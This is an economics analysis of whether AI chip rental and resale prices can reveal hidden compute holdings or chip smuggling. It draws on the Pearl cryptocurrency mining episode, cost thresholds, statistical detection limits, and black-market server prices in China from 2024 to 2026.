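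A little algebra shows what a fitted line measures. Suppose demand and supply shift independently of each other. The line that best predicts log quantity from log price then has this slope:

slope = (supply elasticity × variance of demand shifts − demand elasticity × variance of supply shifts) ÷ (sum of the two variances)

The slope is a weighted average of the two curves' slopes, with the demand curve's slope counted as negative. If the demand elasticity is 0.8, the supply elasticity is 0.2 and demand shifts have four times the variance of supply shifts, the slope is zero. An analyst who took the line for a demand curve would conclude that customers ignore price. More data would only make the estimate of this misleading slope more precise. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) later separated two steps: estimating the pattern in the observations, and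 working back from that pattern to people's behaviour, which is known as the identification problem.

Studies of demand for AI models seem to have the same difficulty. *State of AI* (2026) plotted price against usage for models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more usage, and the study concluded that demand is relatively insensitive to price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated short-run elasticities just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10%. A likely reason for the gap is that the OpenRouter plot compares models of different quality. Better models can be both more expensive and more popular, which hides much of the effect of price.

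To separate the supply and demand curves, economists look for events that shift only one of them. For grain, bad weather reduces supply without changing how much people want to eat, so the price rise shows how customers respond. Roberts and Schlenker (2010), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, extended this idea to farmers' response. A poor harvest runs down stocks and raises the expected price for the following year, and farmers' planting shows how supply responds. Their estimates of both elasticities were significantly larger than estimates that ignored the identification problem.

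Hidden chip holdings complicate the estimate further because they are unobserved shifts in supply. Roberts and Schlenker describe a similar case from 2004, when a fungus called soybean rust reached the United States. Some farmers planted maize instead because they feared the fungus, and soybean futures rose in anticipation. An analyst unaware of the fungus would see higher prices alongside less planting and underestimate how willing farmers are to grow more when prices rise. An unreported stockpile of chips could mislead an analyst in the same way. Even with the right elasticities, an unobserved fall in supply would have the same effect on price as an unobserved rise in demand of the same size.

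### The Pearl mining episode

In May 2026 a cryptocurrency called Pearl disrupted the compute market from outside, somewhat as bad weather disrupts other markets. Pearl pays people in digital coins to perform large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI, on their own or rented hardware. Its promoters say the work is useful for AI, but Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, found that the most widely used mining program appears to multiply random numbers. The program came out on 15 May, and miners rushed to rent GPUs for reasons largely unrelated to AI companies' needs.

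Basu examined Pearl's effect on vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their machines. Utilisation of budget GPUs, mostly gaming cards, rose from 57% to 94%, and their rental rates rose by 38%. Basu used data-centre GPUs, which miners used less, as a control group to estimate how much budget rates would have risen without Pearl. Data-centre rates rose by about 15%. The marketplace had about 2,000 budget machines, so the 37-point rise in utilisation corresponds to about 740 machines.

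If mining withdrew 37% of capacity and nothing else changed, dividing 0.37 by the change in log price gives the sum of the elasticities:

| | Price rise due to mining | Change in log price | Implied sum of elasticities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the control group | 38% | 0.322 | 1.15 |
| With the control group | 20% | 0.182 | 2.0 |

The 20% is 1.38 divided by 1.15. Basu instead subtracts one percentage from the other and gets 23%, which would make the sum about 1.8. The choice of control nearly doubles the answer. The figure of 740 machines is also doubtful, because Basu did not count the machines that were mining and the calculation assumes that every additional rental went to a miner and no existing customer left. If so, miners used only idle machines, and the episode is evidence of how readily owners rent those out, but not of how readily customers give machines up. However, Basu also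 concludes that mining displaced researchers. If earlier customers gave up 200 machines, miners took 940, and the sums rise to about 1.5 and 2.6.

The result is hard to apply elsewhere because so much capacity was idle at the start. Basu gives more detail on one popular card, the RTX 3090. After Pearl launched in March, the card's utilisation rose gradually from 57% to 77% while its price stayed at about $0.15 an hour. After the mining program came out in May, utilisation passed 95% within days, and the price rose from $0.145 to $0.276 in two weeks. Miners thus took a fifth of the cards without affecting the price, then a similar number while it nearly doubled. For the second stage alone, the implied sum of elasticities is 0.18 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.3. That estimate is rough, since a summary table in the same study gives the card's price rise since March as only 31%. But the pattern makes sense,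 because owners with idle machines have little reason to raise prices, while customers have to outbid each other once the machines run out.

The control group is also imperfect, because some people mined with data-centre GPUs. Of the 8,012 mining machines that Basu classified by speed, 289, or 3.6%, were about as fast as an H100 or faster. At the cheapest rental rate, mining on an H100 returned 9% more than it cost, while mining on an RTX 3090 lost 1%. But few H100s were available that cheaply, and mining at the median rate of $4.18 an hour would have lost money, so its effect on the control group may have been small. If mining did raise data-centre GPU prices, subtracting the whole 15% removes part of the effect that Basu wanted to measure.

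A control group should also have followed the same trend as the budget cards before the event. Basu acknowledges this assumption and supports it with six months of stable budget-card prices. But during much of that period, one-year contract rates for the H100 were rising sharply, according to SemiAnalysis. Demand for data-centre chips was probably growing faster than demand for gaming cards, so 15% is probably too much to subtract. Both faults make mining's effect on price look too small, so for a given number of machines the sum of the elasticities is probably below 2.

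Finally, vast.ai's budget segment is a tiny market. At $0.15 an hour, 2,000 machines earn about $7,200 a day if customers rent all of them. Basu estimates that the whole Pearl network had the power of about 320,000 RTX 3090s, so nearly all the mining took place elsewhere. Customers can leave a single marketplace for another, and owners can bring in machines from outside, so demand and supply are both more elastic there than in the market as a whole. Some owners also moved machines out, such as a miner who described switching five high-end gaming GPUs from an AI rental service to Pearl. Such moves reduce the number of machines on offer without raising the utilisation of those that remain.

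These results give a wide range of estimates when applied to AI chips. H100 rental rates rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, a log change of 0.262. If demand and known supply did not change, the second stage of the RTX 3090's price rise implies that 7% of the capacity in the H100 rental market had disappeared. The 38% rise for budget cards implies 30%, and the figure adjusted for the control group implies 53%. The 7% estimate is the most relevant, because H100s were nearly sold out at the time. But Epoch AI attributes the rise mainly to growing demand from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the true share could just as well be zero.

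### Why idle chips barely affect rental rates

Prices are more informative about hidden stocks when the good can be stored. Grain owners sell from their stores after a poor harvest and refill them after a good one. In the model that Roberts and Schlenker use, this storage links one year's price to the next. Stored grain holds down today's price even if its owner sells nothing this month, because traders expect it to reach the market when prices rise.

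Xing compares GPU-hours with electricity because they cannot be stored. Suppose two markets have the same demand and a million running chips each, but one also has 200,000 chips in a warehouse. Today's rental rate is the same in both, because customers can only rent running chips. An analyst also cannot tell from the rate whether missing chips are in a warehouse, were destroyed in a fire or never left the factory.

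Idle chips that are installed and listed for rent are an exception. Customers can rent them immediately, which is probably why the RTX 3090's price didn't move while more than a fifth of the listed cards were idle. But these chips are easy to find because their owners advertise them. The chips that are hardest to find by other means also have the least influence on rental rates.

Rental rates show the cost of leaving chips idle. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* values lost compute by multiplying the number of idle chips by the hours lost and the rental rate. At $2.40 an hour, leaving 10,000 H100s idle for a year costs about $210 million in lost rent, compared with $350 million to buy them at $35,000 each. An owner who accepts a loss on that scale probably lacks the electricity to run the chips, expects to need them badly later, or values secrecy very highly. This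 calculation helps in judging which owners might keep a stockpile, but not in estimating how large it is.

A chip can be stored and sold later, unlike an hour of its use, so its resale price behaves more like the price of grain. If traders hear that a large holder is about to sell, the resale price can fall at once, while the current rental rate needn't change until someone installs the chips. But the resale price can reflect a stockpile only if traders know or suspect that it exists.

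## Which price thresholds carry information, and how large must a holding be to cross them?

A price carries the most information when it crosses a level at which someone should change a decision. AI chips have four such levels: the rental rate at which an owner switches a chip off, the rental rate that repays its purchase, the rental rate at which a private holder starts renting out, and the price gap that makes smuggling worthwhile. Crossing one may show what kind of holder is active, but not how many chips are involved. Ordinary price swings can also hide very large holdings. On the world market, an analyst probably couldn't expect to notice a release unless it exceeded 2 million H100e within a month. In a small local market, a few hundred machines can be enough.

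### What a chip costs to own and to run

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, set out the costs of an eight-GPU server for a study of how AI companies bill their customers. The server costs $285,000, and networking and storage add 18%, which makes $336,300. The owner repays this over five years at 9.33% interest, in equal annual payments of:

$336,300 × 0.0933 ÷ (1 − 1.0933⁻⁵) = $87,200

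Operations cost another 3.5% of the capital each year. Hosting costs $150 per kilowatt-month for 11.22 kilowatts, which is the server's 10.2 kilowatts multiplied by 1.1, presumably to cover cooling and other overheads. The electricity row below applies the study's price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour to the same 11.22 kilowatts. Customers use the chips 70% of the time, so the eight chips are busy for a total of 49,056 chip-hours a year.

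| Cost | Per server per year | Per busy chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying the purchase | $87,200 | $1.78 |
| Operations | $11,800 | $0.24 |
| Hosting | $20,200 | $0.41 |
| Total before electricity | $119,200 | $2.43 |
| Electricity at full power | $10,300 | $0.21 |
| Total | $129,500 | $2.64 |

Feng and Stiller round the total before electricity to $2.40. They present this as a scenario, not as any supplier's actual costs, but other work supports their main point that hardware makes up most of the cost. *Wattlytics* (2026), which describes a cost calculator for computing clusters, finds that a 1% rise in the price of an H100 reduces the work done per dollar of total cost by 0.76%.

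The operating-cost floor is about $0.21 an hour, the rate below which an owner with a fixed hosting contract saves money by switching the chip off. An owner who can also cancel hosting and maintenance would switch it off below about $0.86. The cheapest one-year H100 contracts in SemiAnalysis' survey for October 2025 cost $1.45 an hour, about seven times the $0.21 floor.

At such rates, every working H100 that can find a customer is worth running, but many may still sit idle. In a demand-side estimate of China's compute, ChinaTalk guesses that only 10–30% of the country's installed chips are operating at any given moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not fully online. The guess is based on conversations, not measurements, but even if the true share were twice as high, an analyst who assumed that all profitable chips were running would greatly overestimate the number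 in use.

The full-cost rate is more useful because actual rates do cross it. When rates are below it, nobody who depends on rental income has a reason to buy more chips, so continued buying suggests private use, a subsidy or a bet that rates will rise. When rates are above it, renting out new chips is profitable, so an owner needs a special reason to leave them in a warehouse.

The full-cost rate varies widely with use and purchase price. It falls to $1.91 an hour if customers pay for every hour, as they do under a one-year contract, and rises to $3.61 if they use the chips only half the time. At 70% use, a buyer who got the server second-hand for $200,000 needs to charge $2.04 an hour, while one who paid a 50% black-market premium needs to charge $3.65. October's two measures of H100 rates, $2.74 and $3.53, fall within this range, so some owners were making a profit on new chips and others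 were not.

An analyst can also pick the wrong rate to compare with the threshold. *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on training image generators cheaply, reports that in June 2026 an H100 at Amazon, Google and Microsoft averaged $10.08 an hour on demand and $2.87 at spot prices. The on-demand average is nearly four times the full cost of $2.64. The spot average is slightly above the full cost, but three of the four spot prices it includes are below the full cost, at $1.78, $2.27 and $2.47.

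Newer chips have crossed the threshold more clearly. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of AI on discarded hardware, includes a quote of $600,000 for a complete system with eight B200s. If that system needs 14 kilowatts and the other assumptions stay the same, its full-cost rate is about $4.45 an hour. Ornn's B200 price was about half of that at its low point in the spring of 2026. By 28 November the rate had reached $9.52, more than double the full cost, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The spring and November figures may come from different indexes, but no plausible difference in method explains a fourfold rise. A large private buyer of B200s would have looked odd in the spring, when renting was much cheaper, but by November anyone who could get the chips had an ordinary commercial reason to buy them.

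### What Bitcoin analysts do with a profitability threshold

Bitcoin researchers already infer which machines are running from a break-even price. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compute hashes, trial calculations that compete for newly issued coins. Nobody knows how many machines there are or where. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) nevertheless publishes a daily estimate of their power demand, the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index. CCAF's *Methodology* assumes that miners pay $0.05 per kilowatt-hour and use only machines whose revenue at least covers their electricity. A machine is then worth running if its energy use per trillion hashes is no higher than:

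break-even energy use = miners' daily revenue ÷ (trillions of hashes that day × price per joule)

Suppose the network computes 600 million trillion hashes per second and earns $40 million a day, which puts the break-even at 56 joules per trillion hashes. If every miner used the best machine on the market, at say 15 joules, the network would draw 9 gigawatts, including 1% overheads. If every miner used a machine just inside the threshold, at 55 joules, it would draw 40 gigawatts, including 20% overheads. The threshold alone leaves a more than fourfold range in power draw, which CCAF narrows with assumptions about which machines miners own.

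Those assumptions went wrong in 2021. CCAF had given every profitable model equal weight, and mining became so lucrative that many old, inefficient machines counted as profitable. Meanwhile, new machines were piling up in warehouses because data centres had no room, as Unlock Blockchain reports. Operators with scarce space would have used it for their best machines. CCAF now gives newer models more weight, leaves out those more than five years old and allows two months for delivery. The revision reduced the estimate by 14%, according to CryptoSlate's *Cambridge Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index lowers estimate by 14%, revises methodology*.

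Miners don't react at once when a machine becomes unprofitable, so CCAF averages the threshold over 14 days. Its calculation leaves out depreciation, rent and wages, and it warns that a miner's true break-even is usually higher than the electricity cost.

The method works for Bitcoin because the network's total hash rate is public. A secret mine adds to that total, so the estimate includes its machines even though nobody knows who owns them. There is no public count of all the calculations AI chips perform. A profitability threshold could therefore show which models of AI chip are worth running, but not how many of them exist.

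At current rental rates, the electricity-cost threshold would not exclude even old models. An A100 in an installed server costs about $0.16 an hour in electricity at the same tariff and supplies about a third of an H100's compute. If rental rates were proportional to compute, A100 owners would start switching off their chips when the H100 rate fell to about $0.50 an hour. The H100 rate was $2.95 on 28 November.

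### The holder's reservation price

A holder's reservation price is the lowest rate at which the holder would rent chips out. For an ordinary cloud company with idle machines, it is close to the operating-cost floor. A private holder also gives up whatever the chips were doing, and a secret one risks discovery:

reservation price = value of an hour of private use + expected cost of exposure ÷ chip-hours rented

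Suppose a holder has 10,000 H100s and gets $1.50 of value from each chip-hour of private use. Renting them out for a year adds a 20% chance of discovery, which would cost $1 billion in penalties and lost business. The expected cost is $200 million, or $2.28 for each of the 87.6 million chip-hours, so the reservation price is $3.78 per chip-hour. With 100,000 chips and the same risk, it would be $1.73. The risk of discovery can therefore keep a small hidden fleet off the market at rates that would persuade the owner of a large one to rent it out, unless the large fleet is much easier to discover.

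Holders sometimes change their minds, as xAI did when it rented out its Colossus 1 data centre. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1's 300,000 H100e, the price would be $5.71 per H100e-hour, so xAI's reservation price was probably below that. The deal was private, and an index of neocloud rates would not have included it.

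If rates rise above what a hidden holder might plausibly accept and no new capacity appears, we can conclude little about hidden holdings, as a case from eastern China shows. *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, a market review by the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), describes a customer who tried in early September to rent H100 servers for three months and offered up to 100,000 yuan per server per month. That is about 17.4 yuan per chip-hour, or $2.50 at seven yuan to the dollar. The customer found none, although batches of servers were renting for 85,000 yuan at the time.

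So anyone who heard of the offer and could deliver promptly either had no free servers or wanted more than 100,000 yuan. This makes it less likely that a commercial hoarder was simply waiting for a good price. It doesn't rule out chips under long contracts, chips that still needed installing, or owners unknown to the customer's brokers. Some owners may also have lacked the right papers. According to SMM's *H20 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Lower Bound Loosens, Inference Resources Expand via Direct Contracts*, a leading Chinese cloud company accepts rented servers only with a customs declaration and proof of ownership. Many smuggled servers would fail that check.

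A state project or an AI company protecting a strategic lead may refuse to rent out its chips at any price. Such a holder behaves the same way at $3 an hour as at $10, so we can't tell whether it exists from a rise in rates that brings no new supply. That evidence can rule out only holders who would rent out their chips at the higher rates.

### The smuggling band

Chips can cost more in a restricted country than elsewhere without any smuggling, because moving them is expensive. Smugglers pay for transport and middlemen, lose some shipments, and may have to promise repairs that the manufacturer would refuse. The lowest resale price that pays is roughly:

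break-even resale price = (purchase price + transport and middlemen) ÷ (1 − share of shipments lost) + servicing

The cases below use invented costs for a $285,000 server.

| | Transport and middlemen | Shipments lost | Servicing | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy route | $5,000 | 3% | $10,000 | 8% |
| Moderate route | $10,000 | 10% | $25,000 | 24% |
| Difficult route | $20,000 | 20% | $40,000 | 48% |

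On the moderate route, smuggling is unprofitable until the premium reaches about 24%, so a rise from 5% to 15% carries no information about it. Even at 24%, the premium doesn't show how much is being smuggled. If smugglers compete and can get as many servers as they want, competition keeps the premium at about 24% whether they move 1,000 servers or 10,000. A premium well above that is more informative, because it suggests that smugglers can't get enough chips or that the risk has grown.

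Nobody outside the trade knows these costs well, and they are hard to separate in published quotes. SMM's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* lists asking prices for late September. Sellers in Hong Kong wanted $693,000 to $750,000 for an H200 server and refused to deliver to mainland China. Sellers in Shenzhen wanted 6 million yuan, or about $857,000 at seven yuan to the dollar, which is 14–24% more. The configurations may differ, and SMM attributes the gap mainly to delivery location and currency. This gap could be inside the smuggling band or at its edge.

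Servicing is just as uncertain. SMM's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* gives prices for servers that use the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. A branded server with eight H20s and a three-year warranty costs 3.25 million yuan, while another new H20 server costs 2.4 million. The branded server also has more memory, so the 35% difference is an upper limit on what the brand and warranty are worth.

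### When should a price move raise an alarm?

An analyst who watches prices for signs of hidden chips also needs a statistical threshold: a change large enough to investigate. The usual choice in statistics is one that random variation would exceed 5% of the time. For a monthly check, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Weekly checks raise the chance of a false alarm to 93%. Tracking more series also raises it. If the 19 rental indexes that SMM publishes moved independently, at least one would give a false alarm in 62% of months. They move partly together, so the true figure is lower.

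To limit false alarms to one year in 20, an analyst can accept only a 0.43% chance of one each month. That requires a much larger price change, and how large depends on ordinary volatility. In the week to 28 November 2026, rental rates rose 2.1% for the H100, 4.7% for the B200 and 14.7% for the H200, but fell 5.7% for the B300. EconoTimes suggests that traders may expect more B300s soon, but stresses that nobody has confirmed the cause of the fall.

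If a typical weekly move (one standard deviation) is 5%, the typical four-week move is 5% × √4, or 10%, because independent moves partly cancel out. If the moves follow a normal distribution, an alarm for falling prices with a 5% monthly false-alarm rate requires a fall of about 16%, and the stricter alarm requires 26%.

The price fall of early 2026 might have set off such an alarm. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports from Ornn's data that H100 and B200 prices fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter. An analyst with only that series might have suspected a release of hidden chips. But one-year contract rates were rising at the time, and by late October Ornn's H100 price was 54% above its January level. With typical monthly moves of 10%, a 23% fall within three months is only about one and a half standard deviations, so it needs no special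 explanation.

### How large must a holding be?

A holding that would push prices exactly to the alarm threshold triggers the alarm only half the time, because random moves are as likely to offset its effect as to add to it. To trigger the 5% alarm 80% of the time, it has to change the log price by about 0.25. The elasticity formula converts that into a quantity:

detection limit = market size × sum of elasticities × 0.25

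AI chips totaling about 12 million H100e had left the factories by mid-2025, Epoch AI estimates. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which implies about 31 million. Google's chips alone added 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The table shows the limit for markets of different sizes. The lower elasticity is the rough estimate from the Pearl mining episode for a nearly sold-out market.

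| Market | Size | Limit if elasticities sum to 0.3 | Limit if they sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 31 million H100e | 2.3 million | 7.7 million |
| China, if cut off from the world | 2.8 million H100e | 210,000 | 700,000 |
| Neocloud short-term rentals, at an assumed 5% of the world stock | 1.6 million H100e | 120,000 | 390,000 |
| Budget machines on vast.ai | 2,000 machines | 150 | 500 |

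A secret fleet of 100,000 H100e, a very large holding by most standards, is 0.3% of the world stock. Releasing it would lower rental rates by about 1% at the lower elasticity and 0.3% at the higher one, far less than they move in an ordinary week. Chipmakers sold about 52,000 H100e a day in the year to mid-2026, so the fleet equals about two days' sales. It is also too small to detect in estimates of those sales, because most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

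Even smuggling on a national scale is below the detection limit. Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled to China through 2025 is less than a third of the world market's lower limit, and the smuggling took years. Slow releases are harder to detect because random price moves accumulate in the meantime. Over a year, these moves add up to about 3.5 times a typical month's movement, which raises the detection limit by the same factor.

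The limits would be lower if prices were less volatile. If typical weekly moves were 2%, about the same as the H100's in late November, the limits would fall by 60%. The world limit would then be between 0.9 and 3.1 million H100e, still at least nine times the size of the secret fleet.

Counting in H100e can understate a holding's effect on the market. Epoch AI's newer index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when running AI agents, and accounts for memory and connections between chips. On that index, one GB300 matches eight H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), although a GB300 counts as only about 2.5 H100e. A hidden fleet of GB300s might therefore matter about three times as much to customers who run agents as its H100e count suggests. In a test on one model, however, GB300s achieved only about half of the calculated throughput.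 Even tripling a 0.3% share of the market would bring it to only about 1%.

### Small and isolated markets

If the chips enter only one part of the market, their number should be compared with the stock in that part rather than the world stock. Five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much of that never competes for the same customers as a neocloud's spare machines. If a holder released 100,000 H100e at once into the neocloud short-term market alone, rates there would fall by about 19% at the lower elasticity and 6% at the higher one. The first fall would set off the 5% alarm and last until customers moved over from longer contracts and other owners withdrew machines.

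China is a less isolated market than assumed in the table. ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate of 2.8 million H100e has a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million and includes much compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. This access to foreign compute makes demand for domestic chips more elastic and raises the detection limit.

In regional markets, a handful of servers can change the published price. SMM gives a range of monthly rents for each chip and region. When an owner in northern China offered three H20 servers (24 chips) at 38,000 yuan per server per month, SMM lowered the bottom of its Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei range by 2.56% and the average by 1.16%. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) records a larger change in the Yangtze River Delta. After customers rented the cheapest A100 servers there, the lowest rent rose 8.6% in a day, from 35,000 to 38,000 yuan, while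 the highest stayed at 40,000.

Prices on marketplaces for single machines vary widely between listings. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) tracked A100s on vast.ai for ten days. The median price was about 60% of the 90th-percentile price, and the number of available chips kept changing. A few owners joining or leaving could change the average price substantially.

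This sensitivity makes small markets the best place to look for a sudden release of chips, but it also produces many false alarms. The three H20 servers moved the bottom of a regional range further than 100,000 H100e would be expected to move world rates. When prices change in such a market, it is worth calling a few local brokers to find out who is selling, though the seller will usually be someone with a few spare machines.

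## What have chip prices in China revealed about smuggled supply?

Chip prices in China show roughly how hard it is to smuggle in another server, but very little about how many are already there. China is a good place to test price evidence because traders can sell smuggled chips openly. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, China lets anyone trade restricted chips as long as they pay the proper taxes. Journalists can therefore collect prices from shops, brokers and rental companies, and they have used these prices several times to judge whether export controls are working.

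### Cheap rentals in 2024

In September 2024 the Financial Times found four small Chinese cloud companies renting out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, or $0.75 per chip. Small American companies charged about $10, or $1.25 per chip. Nvidia had been unable to ship the A100 to China since autumn 2022. People in the industry saw the low rates as a sign that Nvidia chips were plentiful in China, according to the article as reproduced in Creative Collaboration's *Nvidia’s AI chips are cheaper to rent in China than US* (2024).

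Cheap Chinese electricity explains only part of the gap. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, eight A100s use about $1.30 of electricity an hour, so even free power would account for less than a third of the $4 difference. The head of a small Chinese cloud company also mentioned cheap engineers and fierce competition. The effect of competition is hard to separate from that of plentiful supply, because companies cut their rates when they have chips to spare.

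Four companies are a small sample, and the price gap largely disappears among bigger companies. Alibaba and ByteDance charged two to four times as much as the small Chinese companies, and after discounts their packages cost about the same as Amazon's, at $15 to $32 an hour. A Chinese start-up founder told the Financial Times that big companies avoid smuggled chips for legal reasons, which could explain why only small companies were cheap. But Amazon also charged 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as small American companies, a difference that smuggling doesn't explain.

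A100 rental prices are also a poor indicator of smuggling, because Chinese companies could buy the chip legally until the 2022 ban. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips, and the US restricted them only in October 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. Owners of legally imported A100s had already paid for them, and $0.75 an hour was more than four times the cost of the electricity, so they had good reason to rent them out at that rate whether or not anyone was still smuggling.

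The H100 is better evidence because Nvidia was never allowed to sell it in China. A Chinese data-centre vendor told the Financial Times that servers with eight H100s peaked at 3.2 million yuan after the US tightened its controls in October 2023, then fell to 2.5 million as supply constraints eased. At seven yuan to the dollar and a constant American price of $285,000, the black-market premium fell from about 60% to 25%. But Nvidia had recently cut its H100 prices, so those figures may overstate how much easier smuggling became. Single H100 cards cost $23,000 to $30,000 in Shenzhen's electronics market, compared with $20,000 to $23,000 from Nvidia, which also points to a modest premium.

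A modest premium suggests that smugglers were keeping up with demand, but signs soon appeared that demand was weaker than investors had expected. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review investigated a boom in Chinese data centres that had left many new buildings empty. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) cites Chinese news reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused.

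The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s in China fell from a peak of 180,000 yuan (about $4.40 per chip-hour) to 75,000 yuan (about $1.83), TechSpot reported from the same investigation. That is a 58% drop. SemiAnalysis' one-year H100 rate in the wider market fell by 29% during 2024, from about $2.80 to $2.00. If the Chinese peak was in early 2024, the worldwide decline explains about half of the drop in China.

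The rest could have come from more chips, fewer customers or both. H100s kept arriving in China while rents collapsed, according to *China's AI data center boom goes bust* in Tom's Hardware, which also mentions free computing vouchers. Struggling projects were also selling their surplus GPUs. "Everyone seems to be selling, but there aren't many buyers," one insider told MIT Technology Review. Such sales lower prices in China without any new chips entering the country.

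The industry sources were therefore probably right that China had plenty of chips relative to demand in 2024. But the $6 rate was weak evidence of smuggling, because it would have been just as low if smugglers had delivered half as many chips to a market with half as many customers.

### B200 sales in 2025

In April 2025 the US began to require a licence to export the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and sales to China stopped. In May several Chinese distributors started selling the far more powerful B200 to data centre suppliers, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, aggregoctt's repost of another Financial Times investigation. By July a server rack with eight B200s cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% above the standard price, according to Digitimes' *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*.

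That premium was twice the 25% for H100 servers in 2024, yet more than $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in three months, according to the Financial Times. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals. An analyst who had only the prices might have concluded that the controls were working better than the year before.

According to some accounts, the price was above 4 million yuan when deliveries began in May. If so, it then fell by 12–25%. Larger shipments could explain a fall of that size, but so could the usual pattern for a new product, in which the most impatient customers buy first and pay the most.

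The market quietened in July, when the US promised to license the H20 again, according to Tom's Hardware. Smuggling was as difficult as before, but customers expected to have a legal alternative soon, so they had less reason to pay extra for a B200. A falling premium can therefore mean either that smugglers are bringing in more chips or that customers need fewer smuggled ones.

### The price rises of 2026

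Prices of servers with eight B300s, Nvidia's newer chip, rose much further. The first two rows of the table come from Reuters' reporting in The Standard. The mid-2026 price in China comes from the Financial Times, which put the American price at about $400,000, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. The latest Chinese price comes from three resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). The premiums are calculated at seven yuan to the dollar.

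| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $500,000 | 14% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $550,000 | 82% |
| Mid-2026 | Over 8 million yuan | $400,000–550,000 | Over 108–186% |
| Late November 2026 | 22 million yuan | $500,000–1.2 million | 162–529% |

The ranges in the last column are wide because sources disagree about American prices. For late November, the South China Morning Post used third-party listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, while Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* cites a Washington Post range of $500,000 to $600,000. Configurations and suppliers may differ, and some of the lower figures may be out of date, so the change in the yuan price is easier to trust than the premium.

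Reuters' four industry sources mainly blamed a smuggling crackdown for the rise to 7 million yuan. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) traces the rise directly to the arrest of a Super Micro co-founder on 19 March. But Reuters' sources said prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply after the grey market came under pressure. With only one price for late 2025 and one for April, we can't tell how much of the rise came before the arrest.

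Demand was also growing quickly. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen, three Chinese AI developers, reported that usage in February and March was up to six or seven times its December level, according to a Morgan Stanley note that Reuters cites. The note also put Chinese models' share of worldwide usage at 32% in March, up from 5% a year earlier. Reuters says the share nearly tripled, but those figures imply a more than sixfold increase, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong.

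### How much of the rise came from the crackdown?

US prices can help separate the crackdown's effect on Chinese prices from the effects of worldwide changes, such as more expensive memory or growing demand for AI. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price of a B300 server rose by 75% in China and 10% in the US. Dividing 1.75 by 1.10 leaves a 59% rise specific to China.

However, server prices may be a poor measure of US demand, because manufacturers can make customers wait instead of charging more. Rental rates respond more freely. SemiAnalysis' one-year H100 rate rose 38% over roughly the same months, and using that rise as the control leaves only 27% specific to China. The comparison is rough because the H100 is an older chip, but this control more than halves the rise that the crackdown might explain.

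Even the China-specific part includes growth in Chinese demand beyond what happened elsewhere. To see how much this matters, suppose the China-specific rise was 59% and demand has a constant elasticity. The number of servers sold then changes by this factor:

change in servers sold = growth in Chinese demand ÷ 1.59^(demand elasticity)

Growth in demand here means the factor by which Chinese customers' server purchases would have grown if the price had stayed the same, after adjusting for worldwide growth.

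| Demand elasticity | Demand unchanged | Demand up by half | Demand doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −21% | +19% | +59% |
| 1 | −37% | −6% | +26% |
| 2 | −60% | −41% | −21% |

The April price is consistent with smugglers delivering either more or fewer servers than in late 2025. If the elasticity of demand was 1, they were delivering 26% more, despite the crackdown, if demand had doubled, and 37% fewer if demand hadn't changed.

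The case for a real fall in deliveries therefore depends on what traders and investigators reported. Reuters' sources described a supply channel that was drying up, and Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own smuggling investigations after the March charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Those accounts make a fall likely but don't establish its size, and traders have an interest in persuading customers that chips are scarce.

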